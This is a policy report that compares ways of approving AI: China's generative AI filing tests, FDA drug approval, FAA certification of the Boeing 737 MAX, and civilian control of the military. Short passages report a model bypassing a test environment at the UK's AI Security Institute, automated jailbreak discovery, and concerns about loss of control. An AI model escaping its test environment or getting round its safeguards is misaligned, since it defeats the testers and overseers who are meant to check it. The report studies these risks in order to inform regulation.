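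The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Twelve concern commercial violations, such as infringing copyright, and harm to other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each "socialist core values" or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others, and updates it monthly.

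| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample of no fixed size | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the risk questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
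| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test rules out the easiest way to pass the others, which would be to refuse anything that mentions China. The model must answer nearly all of the test's questions, which have to cover the country's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, among other subjects.

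A company can run these tests on outputs cheaply because they need fewer than 3,000 prompts and software can grade many of the answers. The same method works for a car assistant and for a leading general-purpose model. An official who doubts the results can rerun a sample of the tests in an afternoon.

### The caseload

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and another 955 apps or functions had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The number of filings has grown quickly, from 302 at the end of 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*) to 748 a year later (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The filing totals count services, not models or companies (ABC Color,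 *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados*, 2026).

In September and October the regulator completed 133 filings, or slightly more than two a day. If filings take two months on average nationwide, as they do in Beijing, about 130 are open at any time. The provincial offices share the work unevenly. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) put the capital's share at 30 per cent of filed models. The total load is still manageable for a large bureaucracy, and very few of the filings concern a frontier model.

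Many other providers never apply. In April 2026 the regulator began a national campaign against abuses of AI, and failure to file or register was among its first targets. Mondaq reports that in the first phase officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents. That total covers every kind of violation, not just failure to file or register, but it is more than six times the number of services on the two registers.

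### After the filing

The standard leaves most updates to the developer. After an important update or upgrade, the company has to repeat its safety assessment in-house, and an assessor checks that it has kept the records. Few updates seem to come back to the regulator. Its notice for September and October recorded a change to only one service's filing, when more than 1,100 services were on the register and developers were replacing models every few months. Some changes do need official clearance. A November headline on Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple completed a filing to extend its service from phones to tablets and laptops. Apparently, running the same service on a new device can require a filing, while putting a better model behind an existing service may need only an internal test. China thus approves a service when it enters the market and relies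 on something closer to goal-setting afterwards.

During 2026 the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau organised inspections to check how well models and services already on the registers followed the rules, and it published the results on 6 December. More than 60 per cent of the inspected companies had problems with the origin, labelling or use of their training data, according to ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026). One leading developer knew nothing about the qualifications and training of its outsourced data labellers, which it left entirely to the supplier. More than 200 services had no evidence of the security grading that Chinese law requires.

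The bureau did not explain how it chose the companies. If it started with those it already suspected, 60 per cent overstates the problem across the industry. But the standard has detailed requirements for training data, and these companies had either passed an assessment or built on a model that had. The bureau's explanation is that most operators focus on making models "say fewer wrong things" and have little verifiable control over how outputs and data are used. It told companies that a filing is not proof of safety. Companies appear to have prepared for the part of the examination that officials could check with a list of questions.

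### How far the system covers catastrophic risk

None of the 31 risks specifically concerns a model's ability to help with biological weapons, break into computers or escape human control, though the items on terrorism and national security might cover some dangerous answers. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) concludes that the standards, taken together, reflect the leadership's worry about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. It adds that companies may not follow them closely in the rush to build new models.

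Adding more risks to the list would not be enough, because the pass mark suits less severe harms. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for tactless or biased answers, but a single complete set of instructions for a dangerous pathogen could be a disaster. Raising the mark to 100 per cent would help, but it would not rule out such answers. If a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions without a failure, testers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 questions of that kind. A model with millions of users could still fail thousands of times a day. A question bank also can't show what an AI agent will do over hours of work with access to real systems.

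Chinese policy has begun to deal with such dangers outside the filing procedure. Guidance from 2024 and 2025 listed loss of control as a risk. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the internet regulator and two ministries issued a policy on AI agents, which requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. A compulsory safety standard for agents is in preparation. In September a senior official at the regulator called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. The concern applies to Chinese models too, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute in August. So far these measures place duties on developers but do not add a test of dangerous abilities that a model must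 pass before its launch.

The first Chinese thresholds aimed specifically at frontier models came from trade policy. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed requiring an export licence for the core technology of any model that used at least 10^26 operations in training, has at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), or ranks in the global top ten. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, while four had passed the parameter threshold. Until the licensing rules are final, companies have to register such exports in advance. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered both open releases and foreign licences of their models within a week, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

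The draft rule gives officials a say over published weights, which the filing system covers only when somebody offers a service based on them. But the rule's purpose is to protect Chinese technology and state security, and the registration form covers details such as the recipient, the intended use and the level of secrecy. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule is final.

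China has therefore cleared more than a thousand services individually by using a test that is cheap, standardised and easy to repeat. Its officials have not yet tried to clear individual models for dangers that a few thousand questions cannot measure. Another government could copy China's local offices, filing numbers and two-month timetable, but it would still have to develop a test for those dangers.

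## Drug approval

Since 1938 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decided which new drugs companies may sell, and people who want governments to approve AI models usually cite it as their example. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, cited the FDA in October 2026 (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*), and a White House adviser had done so in May. China's officials can test an AI service with a few thousand questions, but the FDA's evidence takes years to collect because a drug's worst effects may be rare or slow to appear.

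### From recalls to approval

Before 1938, a company could start selling a drug in the United States without anyone's permission. Under an act of 1906, officials could inspect medicines and remove dangerous ones, but only once they were on sale. In 1937 a chemist at the firm S.E. Massengill made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat. According to *Certified Safe*, the company's laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and smell, and it shipped 633 crates, mainly for treating children. Nobody had tested whether the liquid, which contained the antifreeze diethylene glycol, was poisonous. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, but by the time they had recovered the last 234 gallons, more than 100 people had died.

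The next year Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The system's best-known success came in the early 1960s, when Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, rejected thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that other countries had approved and that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. This was a strange response, since thalidomide's problem was safety and the existing law had kept it off the American market. But the FDA was ready for the new task. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has also written a history of the agency, finds in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that much of the modern system for judging efficacy was in place before the thalidomide crisis.

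### From the laboratory to the label

A company with a promising compound first studies its dose and toxicity in animals. It then needs the FDA's permission to try the compound on people, and the agency can take up to 30 days to review the plan for each phase of trials. Phase I looks for toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and efficacy in patients, and a single phase can last from a few months to four years. The company and FDA staff agree on the endpoint, the result that will count as success. This endpoint can be survival or a surrogate that appears sooner, such as a shrinking tumour.

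Under the usual statistical standard, a drug with no effect has a 1 in 40 chance of passing a trial by luck. For decades the FDA read the 1962 law as requiring at least two trials. If the trials are independent, a useless drug has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both. In February 2026 two of the agency's leaders announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial with confirming evidence would normally be enough. That evidence can come, for example, from animal studies or similar drugs.

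About 60 per cent of the first-of-a-kind drugs approved in the previous five years had already relied on a single study, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026), so dropping the requirement changes less than it might seem. Many of those drugs treated cancer or rare diseases. The new default mainly affects drugs for common conditions, where there is more doubt that one study is enough. An expert quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* warned that even one large trial of a diabetes drug may not show all its benefits and risks.

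When the trials are finished, the company submits a huge dossier, and FDA reviewers have six to ten months to decide. They usually analyse the material from scratch so that the company's presentation doesn't sway them, as Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School explained in The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions*. He criticised a pilot programme that aims to finish some reviews in one or two months, and doubted that the agency had the resources. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, yet in November 2026 it had more than 1,000 open jobs after staff left en masse the year before, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). Since 1992 drug companies have paid part of the cost through fees. The AI Now Institute objects that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay, which gives them leverage over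 it.

An approved drug comes with a label that draws on the trial results, and the FDA regulates how the company may advertise it. The agency then collects reports of side effects from doctors and companies, searches health records for patterns, and can order further trials, change the label or withdraw the drug. But it has less leverage over the company once the drug is approved. Carpenter cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. For drugs approved between 2013 and 2016, more than seven in ten commitments were late by the end of 2020. An AI regulator that approved a release on the promise of later tests should expect similar delays.

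### Testing under the threat of refusal

Carpenter defines approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to experiment with a new product before marketing it, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may market all or part of it. Many governments make firms pay a fee or complete a form before they enter a market, but without a required experiment, this does not meet his definition.

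The combination changes what firms do long before the regulator reviews an application. Suppose a company believes its new drug has a 70 per cent chance of being good enough, and that it would make money at those odds. With no regulator, it would start selling. If the regulator approves only drugs that are 95 per cent likely to be good enough, the company has to pay for more trials or drop the drug. Companies therefore drop many poor drugs before the regulator can refuse them, so a count of refusals would understate the regulator's influence. It would also miss most of the cost, which Carpenter attributes mainly to the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

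Patents make a company's newest drugs earn the most, which gives the company more reason to stay in good standing with the regulator. Frontier developers are in a similar position, because each model earns money for a short time before a better one replaces it. A developer that misled an AI regulator would face the same officials again within months.

The required trials also produce knowledge that companies had little reason to fund on their own. The AI Now Institute, following the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency made companies find out. Required testing could do the same for AI, where developers now choose which tests to run and how much to publish about them.

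### Errors in both directions

The FDA approved the arthritis drug Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it five years later. An FDA epidemiologist linked it to about 27,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. A trial can miss a rare but serious harm. If a drug kills one user in 2,000 each year, there is a more than one-in-three chance that it kills no one in a year-long trial of 2,000 people. Among a million users, it would kill about 500 a year. Vioxx's harm was even harder to detect because many older patients have heart attacks anyway, so no single case looked suspicious.

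Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looked for the best balance between approving bad drugs and refusing good ones. They chose the trial design with the lowest expected cost, which in simplified form is

*p* × *α* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *β* × *B*

Here *p* is the chance that the drug does not work, *α* the chance that a useless drug passes the trial, and *A* the harm from approving one. *β* is the chance that a good drug fails the trial, and *B* the harm from refusing one. With a fixed number of patients, a stricter test lowers *α* but raises *β*, so the best threshold depends on how *A* compares with *B*. The study estimated *A* and *B* from US data on the harm each disease causes.

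In an earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo put the best value of *α* for pancreatic cancer at 27.9 per cent, more than ten times the FDA's usual 2.5 per cent. Patients with a deadly disease and no treatment lose little by trying a drug that doesn't work, but a great deal if they can't get one that does. A commentary from FEE, a free-market foundation, notes that the best value for prostate cancer, which is less deadly, was 1.2 per cent, so the FDA's standard was too lax for prostate cancer and too strict for pancreatic cancer.

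FEE argues that the study still understates the harm done by caution because it treats the supply of drugs as fixed, although expensive trials discourage companies from developing new ones. The criticism is fair, but the quality of the supply could also fall. In Carpenter and Ting's model, the threat of refusal deters firms from submitting their weakest products. A much looser standard would bring some of those products back, and more than a quarter of the useless ones would be approved.

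The analysis suggests that a single pass mark for all AI models and all dangers would be a mistake. Refusing to approve a model that finds software flaws deprives defenders of it, and how much harm that does depends on how soon attackers will have something similar. But the calculation requires a value for *A*, the harm from approving a catastrophically dangerous model, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

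### Where the comparison fails

Carpenter and Ezell consider this uncertainty one of the main reasons why copying drug approval unchanged would suit frontier AI badly. They also cite the difficulty of defining the product, risks that may spread from one place to another, and the many separate actors involved in a model's life cycle. Carpenter's draft covers most of these problems in detail.

Drug regulators mostly know what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors can detect the damage in one patient, count the cases across thousands of patients, and say what usually follows. Insurers model such risks by adding up the harm over a period as *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ, where *n* is the number of incidents and each *Y* is the cost of one. To use this model, they need to know how often incidents happen and how costs vary. For an AI system that takes over a power grid, both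 are guesses, and some dangers may not have occurred to anyone yet. Carpenter suggests that experts write detailed scenarios of such accidents, as armed forces do in war games, so that regulators don't assume the worst past disaster is the worst possible one. He adds that imagining the end of the world should not automatically justify the strictest rule.

A drug is also much easier to define for regulation than a frontier model. Everyone in a trial takes the same molecule, so statisticians can pool their results. Developers can cheaply adapt a frontier model into many variants, which makes it hard to decide what needs a new approval. Models may eventually build new models themselves, which would make that decision even harder.

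Most drugs can harm only the people who take them, whereas an AI system that attacks computers can harm people who have never used it, in countries whose regulators never reviewed it. Carpenter therefore thinks common international rules would matter much more for AI than for medicines. Without such rules, developers could move their work to wherever testing is cheapest.

An AI model can also do damage before its developer applies for approval. A failed drug usually sits on a shelf, as Carpenter points out, but thieves can copy an unreleased model, and only the developer's security protects against this. *Certified Safe* adds the risk of covert internal use, which a regulator that waits for an application would not see. Withholding approval for release would not prevent the harm in either case.

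### How a modified version could work

Carpenter still thinks governments could experiment with approval. Training a frontier model takes so much money, computing power and electricity that few companies can do it, and officials might be able to detect those that try. This advantage would shrink if cheaper methods let small laboratories catch up.

He is also hopeful because the FDA took decades to build its present methods. A government could start by requiring developers to register models and report incidents, then use what it learns to decide which harms a test can measure. Carpenter and Ezell likewise expect that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, will reduce some of the problems. Carpenter acknowledges that this gradual approach is dangerous because the worst AI accidents may be hard to recover from. The FDA gained the power to approve drugs after a poisoning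 that killed about a hundred people, and a first AI disaster might be far larger.

In the meantime, an AI regulator could measure surrogate endpoints. Carpenter describes a program that finds jailbreaks automatically, often in fewer than 20 attempts, so officials could measure how easily a model's safeguards fail without waiting for a real attack. But medical researchers still argue over whether drugs approved on surrogates deliver the promised benefit, and jailbreaks are a similarly uncertain measure of the harm a model could cause. The US government suspended Fable 5 over a jailbreak even though weaker models could do what the jailbreak unlocked.

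*Certified Safe* and the AI Now Institute disagree about what a regulator should examine. The scheme in *Certified Safe* covers the model itself, not the products that others build on it. A developer planning to use more than 10^26 operations would have to predict its model's abilities at set points in training and show that its data centres are secure enough for a model with those abilities. If the developer overestimated them, it would have to pay for unnecessary security. If it underestimated them, the regulator could demand new estimates or pause the training, for instance if the model had matched the best in the world after a third of the run and was still improving. This addresses theft and internal use, but the regulator would still depend on predictions from a developer that knows far more than it does.

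The AI Now Institute, which takes no position on whether to create an AI agency, finds that the FDA's methods transfer best to finished applications with a specific purpose. The institute would ask developers to show a system's benefits as well as its risks, and to document the underlying model so that others can evaluate what they build with it. This approach seems right for a hiring tool or a medical chatbot. It would do little against cyberattacks, where *Certified Safe* has chosen the better target, because an attacker can use the general model directly and will not submit an application for review.

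Both approaches would have to work much faster than the FDA. An analyst quoted in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي* (an "FDA" for AI) objects that a drug needs ten years to reach patients, while a model is out of date in six months. Most of that time goes on research and trials, and developers can test a model much more quickly. But even the FDA's final review of six to ten months would outlast the model's useful life. An AI regulator would need to decide in weeks, and the expert staff it would need are hard to recruit. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into private companies.

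### One stated use or thousands

Critics often object that the FDA can test a drug against one stated use, while a frontier model has thousands. The AI Now Institute has a similar concern, that nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance.

The number of uses an AI model has is a weaker objection to approval than it first appears. The FDA approves a drug for the uses on its label, but American doctors may lawfully prescribe it for others, a practice known as off-label prescribing. Some of the FDA's evidence still applies to those other uses. A drug that damages the liver can do so whatever the doctor prescribed it for, even if a different dose or group of patients brings new risks. An AI regulator could similarly test for a short list of dangerous abilities, such as building a working cyberattack, and leave the thousands of harmless uses alone.

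The larger difference is who chooses the new use. Someone who finds a new use for an AI model needs no licence and may intend to hurt people. A doctor who prescribes a drug for a new use has training, a licence and a duty to the patient, and may be sued if the treatment goes wrong. An insurer can also refuse to pay for it. The AI Now Institute regards doctors and insurers as a second line of defence when the FDA's review has not been rigorous enough, and Carpenter also credits the medical profession and the courts with controlling how people use approved drugs.

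Restricted access could supply part of what is missing. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 to treat a complication of leprosy, with strict controls on who could receive it. Anthropic similarly gave Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners and released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards. A regulator could specify in an approval who may use a model and which safeguards each group requires. The developer could enforce these conditions only while the model stayed on its own servers.

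## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

FDA reviewers usually analyse a drug company's trial data from scratch. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new American airliner before anyone can sell it, but it leaves most of the equivalent work to the manufacturer's employees. American airlines became much safer under this arrangement. But the FAA also used it to approve the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months and killed 346 people.

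### How the FAA certifies a design

A type certificate approves the design of an aircraft and all its parts, and a production certificate allows the company to build copies. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider this a useful pattern for controlling the training and release of AI models. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer shows through analysis, inspections and tests that the design meets each safety rule, and the FAA must then find that it does. A major project typically takes about five years. Boeing applied for the MAX's type certificate in June 2012 and received it in March 2017.

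The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. The Changed Product Rule let Boeing reassess only the parts it had changed and the parts those changes affected, and some 1967 standards still applied. The FAA asked a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the result. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule. But the rule deals with changes one at a time and does not require anyone to analyse how they interact across the whole aircraft.

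### Company staff acting for the regulator

Since 2005 the FAA has delegated checks to manufacturers through its Organization Designation Authorization programme. A company sets up a unit of its own employees, who decide on the FAA's behalf whether designs meet the rules. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

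The FAA delegates because it has too few people and because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better. Most aviation authorities do the same. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit and 45, including 24 engineers, in the FAA office that oversaw it. The office had to check the work the FAA had not delegated and audit Boeing's unit, across five families of aircraft.

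The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk certification tasks to Boeing and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 tasks, but by November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA needed to know which systems were new or dangerous in order to decide which tasks to keep, and it relied largely on Boeing for that information.

### What MCAS did

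The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor measured too high an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

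In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions rare on passenger flights, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could activate repeatedly, and it used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Boeing had already built a safer version for an Air Force tanker, which used two sensors, moved the stabiliser once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

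Boeing did not rate a false activation as hazardous enough to require a second sensor, because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct it. The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would react within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety assessment covered only the high-speed version of MCAS, and the company did not update the assessment after the redesign because it considered high speed the critical case. It also reasoned that several false activations were no worse than one, since the pilots would undo each before the next.

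Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system called Speed Trim. One reason, according to the minutes of a June 2013 company meeting, was that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, hours after managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

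### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next day MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

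The FAA responded on 7 November by ordering changes to the flight manual that told crews what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself. It did not analyse MCAS in detail itself until January 2019. Several of its engineers said this was the first time anyone had fully shown them how the system worked, according to The Columbian's report on a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general. On 10 March, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, following four false MCAS activations, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

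### Delegation, disclosure and commercial pressure

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS. So better compliance with the existing rules might not have prevented the crashes.

Delegation contributed to the problem with MCAS. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible, because a reviewer who knew that MCAS relied on a single sensor would have had an obvious reason to question it. But FAA reviewers can miss problems too. After batteries caught fire on Boeing's 787 in 2013, investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had left out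 the worst effects of such a fire, and that the FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing the omission.

The other problem was that the staff delegated to act for the FAA were Boeing employees. Of those who responded to a company survey in 2016, 39 per cent had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Delegated staff also noticed the fault that later caused both crashes, but the FAA did not hear about it. One had asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight, another raised concerns about faulty readings, but colleagues discounted them, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the employee did not tell the FAA. Boeing's procedures required delegated staff to try to settle such questions inside the unit first.

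Boeing could have failed to disclose information even if the FAA had delegated none of the certification work. The ten-second simulator result appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Boeing told the committee that it had no record of giving these documents to the FAA, and that no rule required it to. Boeing also failed to submit certification documents on the changes to MCAS, according to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The company replied that it had told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. The inspector general's timeline partly supports this. Courthouse News reported that FAA staff involved in the flight tests knew about the change, but the certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they did not. The FAA is therefore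 partly to blame, because its offices did not pass on what they knew.

Commercial pressure helps explain why Boeing wanted MCAS to look unimportant. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options for 191 more, so a system that led to that training could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. The committee also describes FAA managers overruling their own engineers in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Taking work back from the manufacturer would not help much if the regulator's managers still sided with the manufacturer.

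Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its language is much harsher than that of the other inquiries. But all three inquiries had doubts about whether the delegated staff were free to act independently, so this is one of the best-supported findings.

### The reforms and their limits

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021), the House inquiry led to bipartisan legislation. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the people who join a company's delegated unit, and company supervisors who interfere with their work face fines. Before the FAA delegates findings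 on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react.

In November 2019 the FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it returned part of this power, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The MCAS fault was in the approved design itself, so none of these changes dealt with the kind of delegation that had failed before the crashes.

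In June 2026 the Department of Transportation OIG still listed two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One was to update the Changed Product Rule to cover new technology in old designs. The other was to write better procedures for the FAA group that evaluates how pilots will operate a new aircraft. Both concern weaknesses that helped MCAS pass certification.

### What an AI regulator could learn

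A government can formally approve a product while relying mostly on the developer's judgement that it is safe. An AI regulator would be tempted to do this, as the FAA was, because developers employ most of the experts and know their own models best. Elements of this arrangement already exist. Anthropic has promised to provide staff to work alongside government testers, and China's standard lets companies reassess their own services after major updates. Bank regulators have also let large banks measure their own risk. Some AI proposals would instead assign the checking to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that governments license or recognise.

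If an AI regulator delegates testing to developers, it should choose which tests to run itself based on the worst harm a failure could cause, not on the developer's view of what is new. The developer's employees who act for the regulator need a direct way to raise concerns and protection from their managers. The regulator also needs to know which version of a model the developer tested. Boeing's safety assessment described a weaker MCAS than the one in the aircraft, and an AI developer could make the same mistake by testing an early snapshot of a model and then training it further.

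The case does not show that goal-setting would have worked better. Boeing had every reason to fear a crash, and by September 2020 its best-selling aircraft had been out of service for 18 months. Neither the risk of such losses nor fines had made the company careful enough. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of FAA enforcement cases, after a period in which it made more than $80 billion in gross profit.

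### How far aircraft resemble AI models

Aviation has detailed engineering standards, so a manufacturer's employee acting for the FAA can usually check a design against a written rule. Frontier AI has few such standards, so an AI company's employee in the same position would often have to decide what to test a model for, as well as whether it had passed. The regulator would therefore be delegating much more of its authority.

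The FAA can also judge its system against a long accident record. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in 2019, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and U.S. airlines had lost one passenger in more than a decade. Delegation was part of the system that produced those figures, and the review concluded that extensive delegation does not have to compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. Because fatal crashes were so rare, two crashes of a new model stood out immediately. An AI regulator has no comparable record, so it might not notice that its delegated checks were failing until something went badly wrong.

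Aircraft designs change slowly, but even in a five-year project the FAA received Boeing's hazard analysis too late to influence the design of MCAS. AI models change much faster, and Mark and Scher warn that American administrative procedure may be too slow for them. An AI regulator under that pressure would probably delegate more and have less time to check the results.

Christopher Hart, who chaired the international review, warned that as aircraft systems grow more complex and interact in unforeseeable ways, rules are less likely to cover every situation, so a manufacturer can follow every rule and still build something unsafe. AI systems already have this problem. MCAS was a single function with written requirements, but most of a frontier model's abilities are not covered by any, so a regulator that only checked compliance would miss them.

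## Civilian control of the armed forces

Elected governments know less about war than their generals do, much as the FAA knew less about the 737 MAX than Boeing's engineers did, but in a stable democracy the generals still obey. Civilians set the aims of a war and the legal limits on fighting it, decide the budget, choose the senior commanders, and dismiss or prosecute officers who disobey, but they leave most operations to the officers. This suggests an argument for setting goals for AI developers. If civilians don't need to approve each military operation to control armed forces that could overthrow them, they shouldn't need to approve each AI release to control the developers.

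Commentators have come close to this argument. In an editorial republished by Mint as *America should not imprison frontier AI*, The Economist argues that elected leaders should decide how much risk to tolerate and then "stand back" while industry bodies under government supervision evaluate the models, but it does not compare developers with soldiers. Theo Lipsky, a US Army officer who teaches at West Point, applies theories of civilian control to the AI systems that armed forces use, not to the companies that build them, according to Lebanon24's summary of his analysis.

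### Huntington and his critics

The political scientist Peter Feaver described the basic problem in a 1996 article. A country needs a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask, yet subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. Samuel Huntington had proposed the best-known solution, which he called objective control, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Civilians decide when and why to use force, and officers decide how to fight. In return for this autonomy, officers stay out of politics.

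Huntington called the alternative subjective control, which the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* describes as systematic violation of the autonomy a professional military needs. Huntington expected it to lead to failure on the battlefield.

Objective control closely resembles a goal-setting regime, and Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, finds a weakness in it that would also affect AI regulation. The model assumes that civilians can state their goals before they know what the military can do. Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained in 2015 why this rarely happens. Officers learn to start with a clear objective and plan how to reach it, while elected officials want to hear their options before they settle on an objective. A legislature that had to set an acceptable risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks would have the same difficulty. To choose a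 sensible level, it would need to know what safeguards can achieve and what they cost, and it would have to ask the developers.

Brooks also distinguishes civilian authority from civilian control. Even if officers obey every order, civilians may lack control because they don't know enough to give orders that serve their own aims. When President Obama reviewed the war in Afghanistan in 2009, his commanders pressed for a large increase in troops and showed little interest in other ways of protecting the United States from terrorists. Stanley McChrystal, who led the allied forces there, later said that the war was the civilians' responsibility and that he, as a "technician", had needed the troops for his operational goals. He had not disobeyed anyone, but the president had fewer real options than he wanted.

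Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) challenged Huntington on different grounds, arguing that successful wartime leaders, including Abraham Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, interfered extensively in military operations. They questioned their commanders closely, overruled them when the answers were poor, and replaced those who kept failing, but they did not approve every decision themselves. Both leaders won their wars, so their cases show that close questioning is compatible with winning, but not how often such interference does harm.

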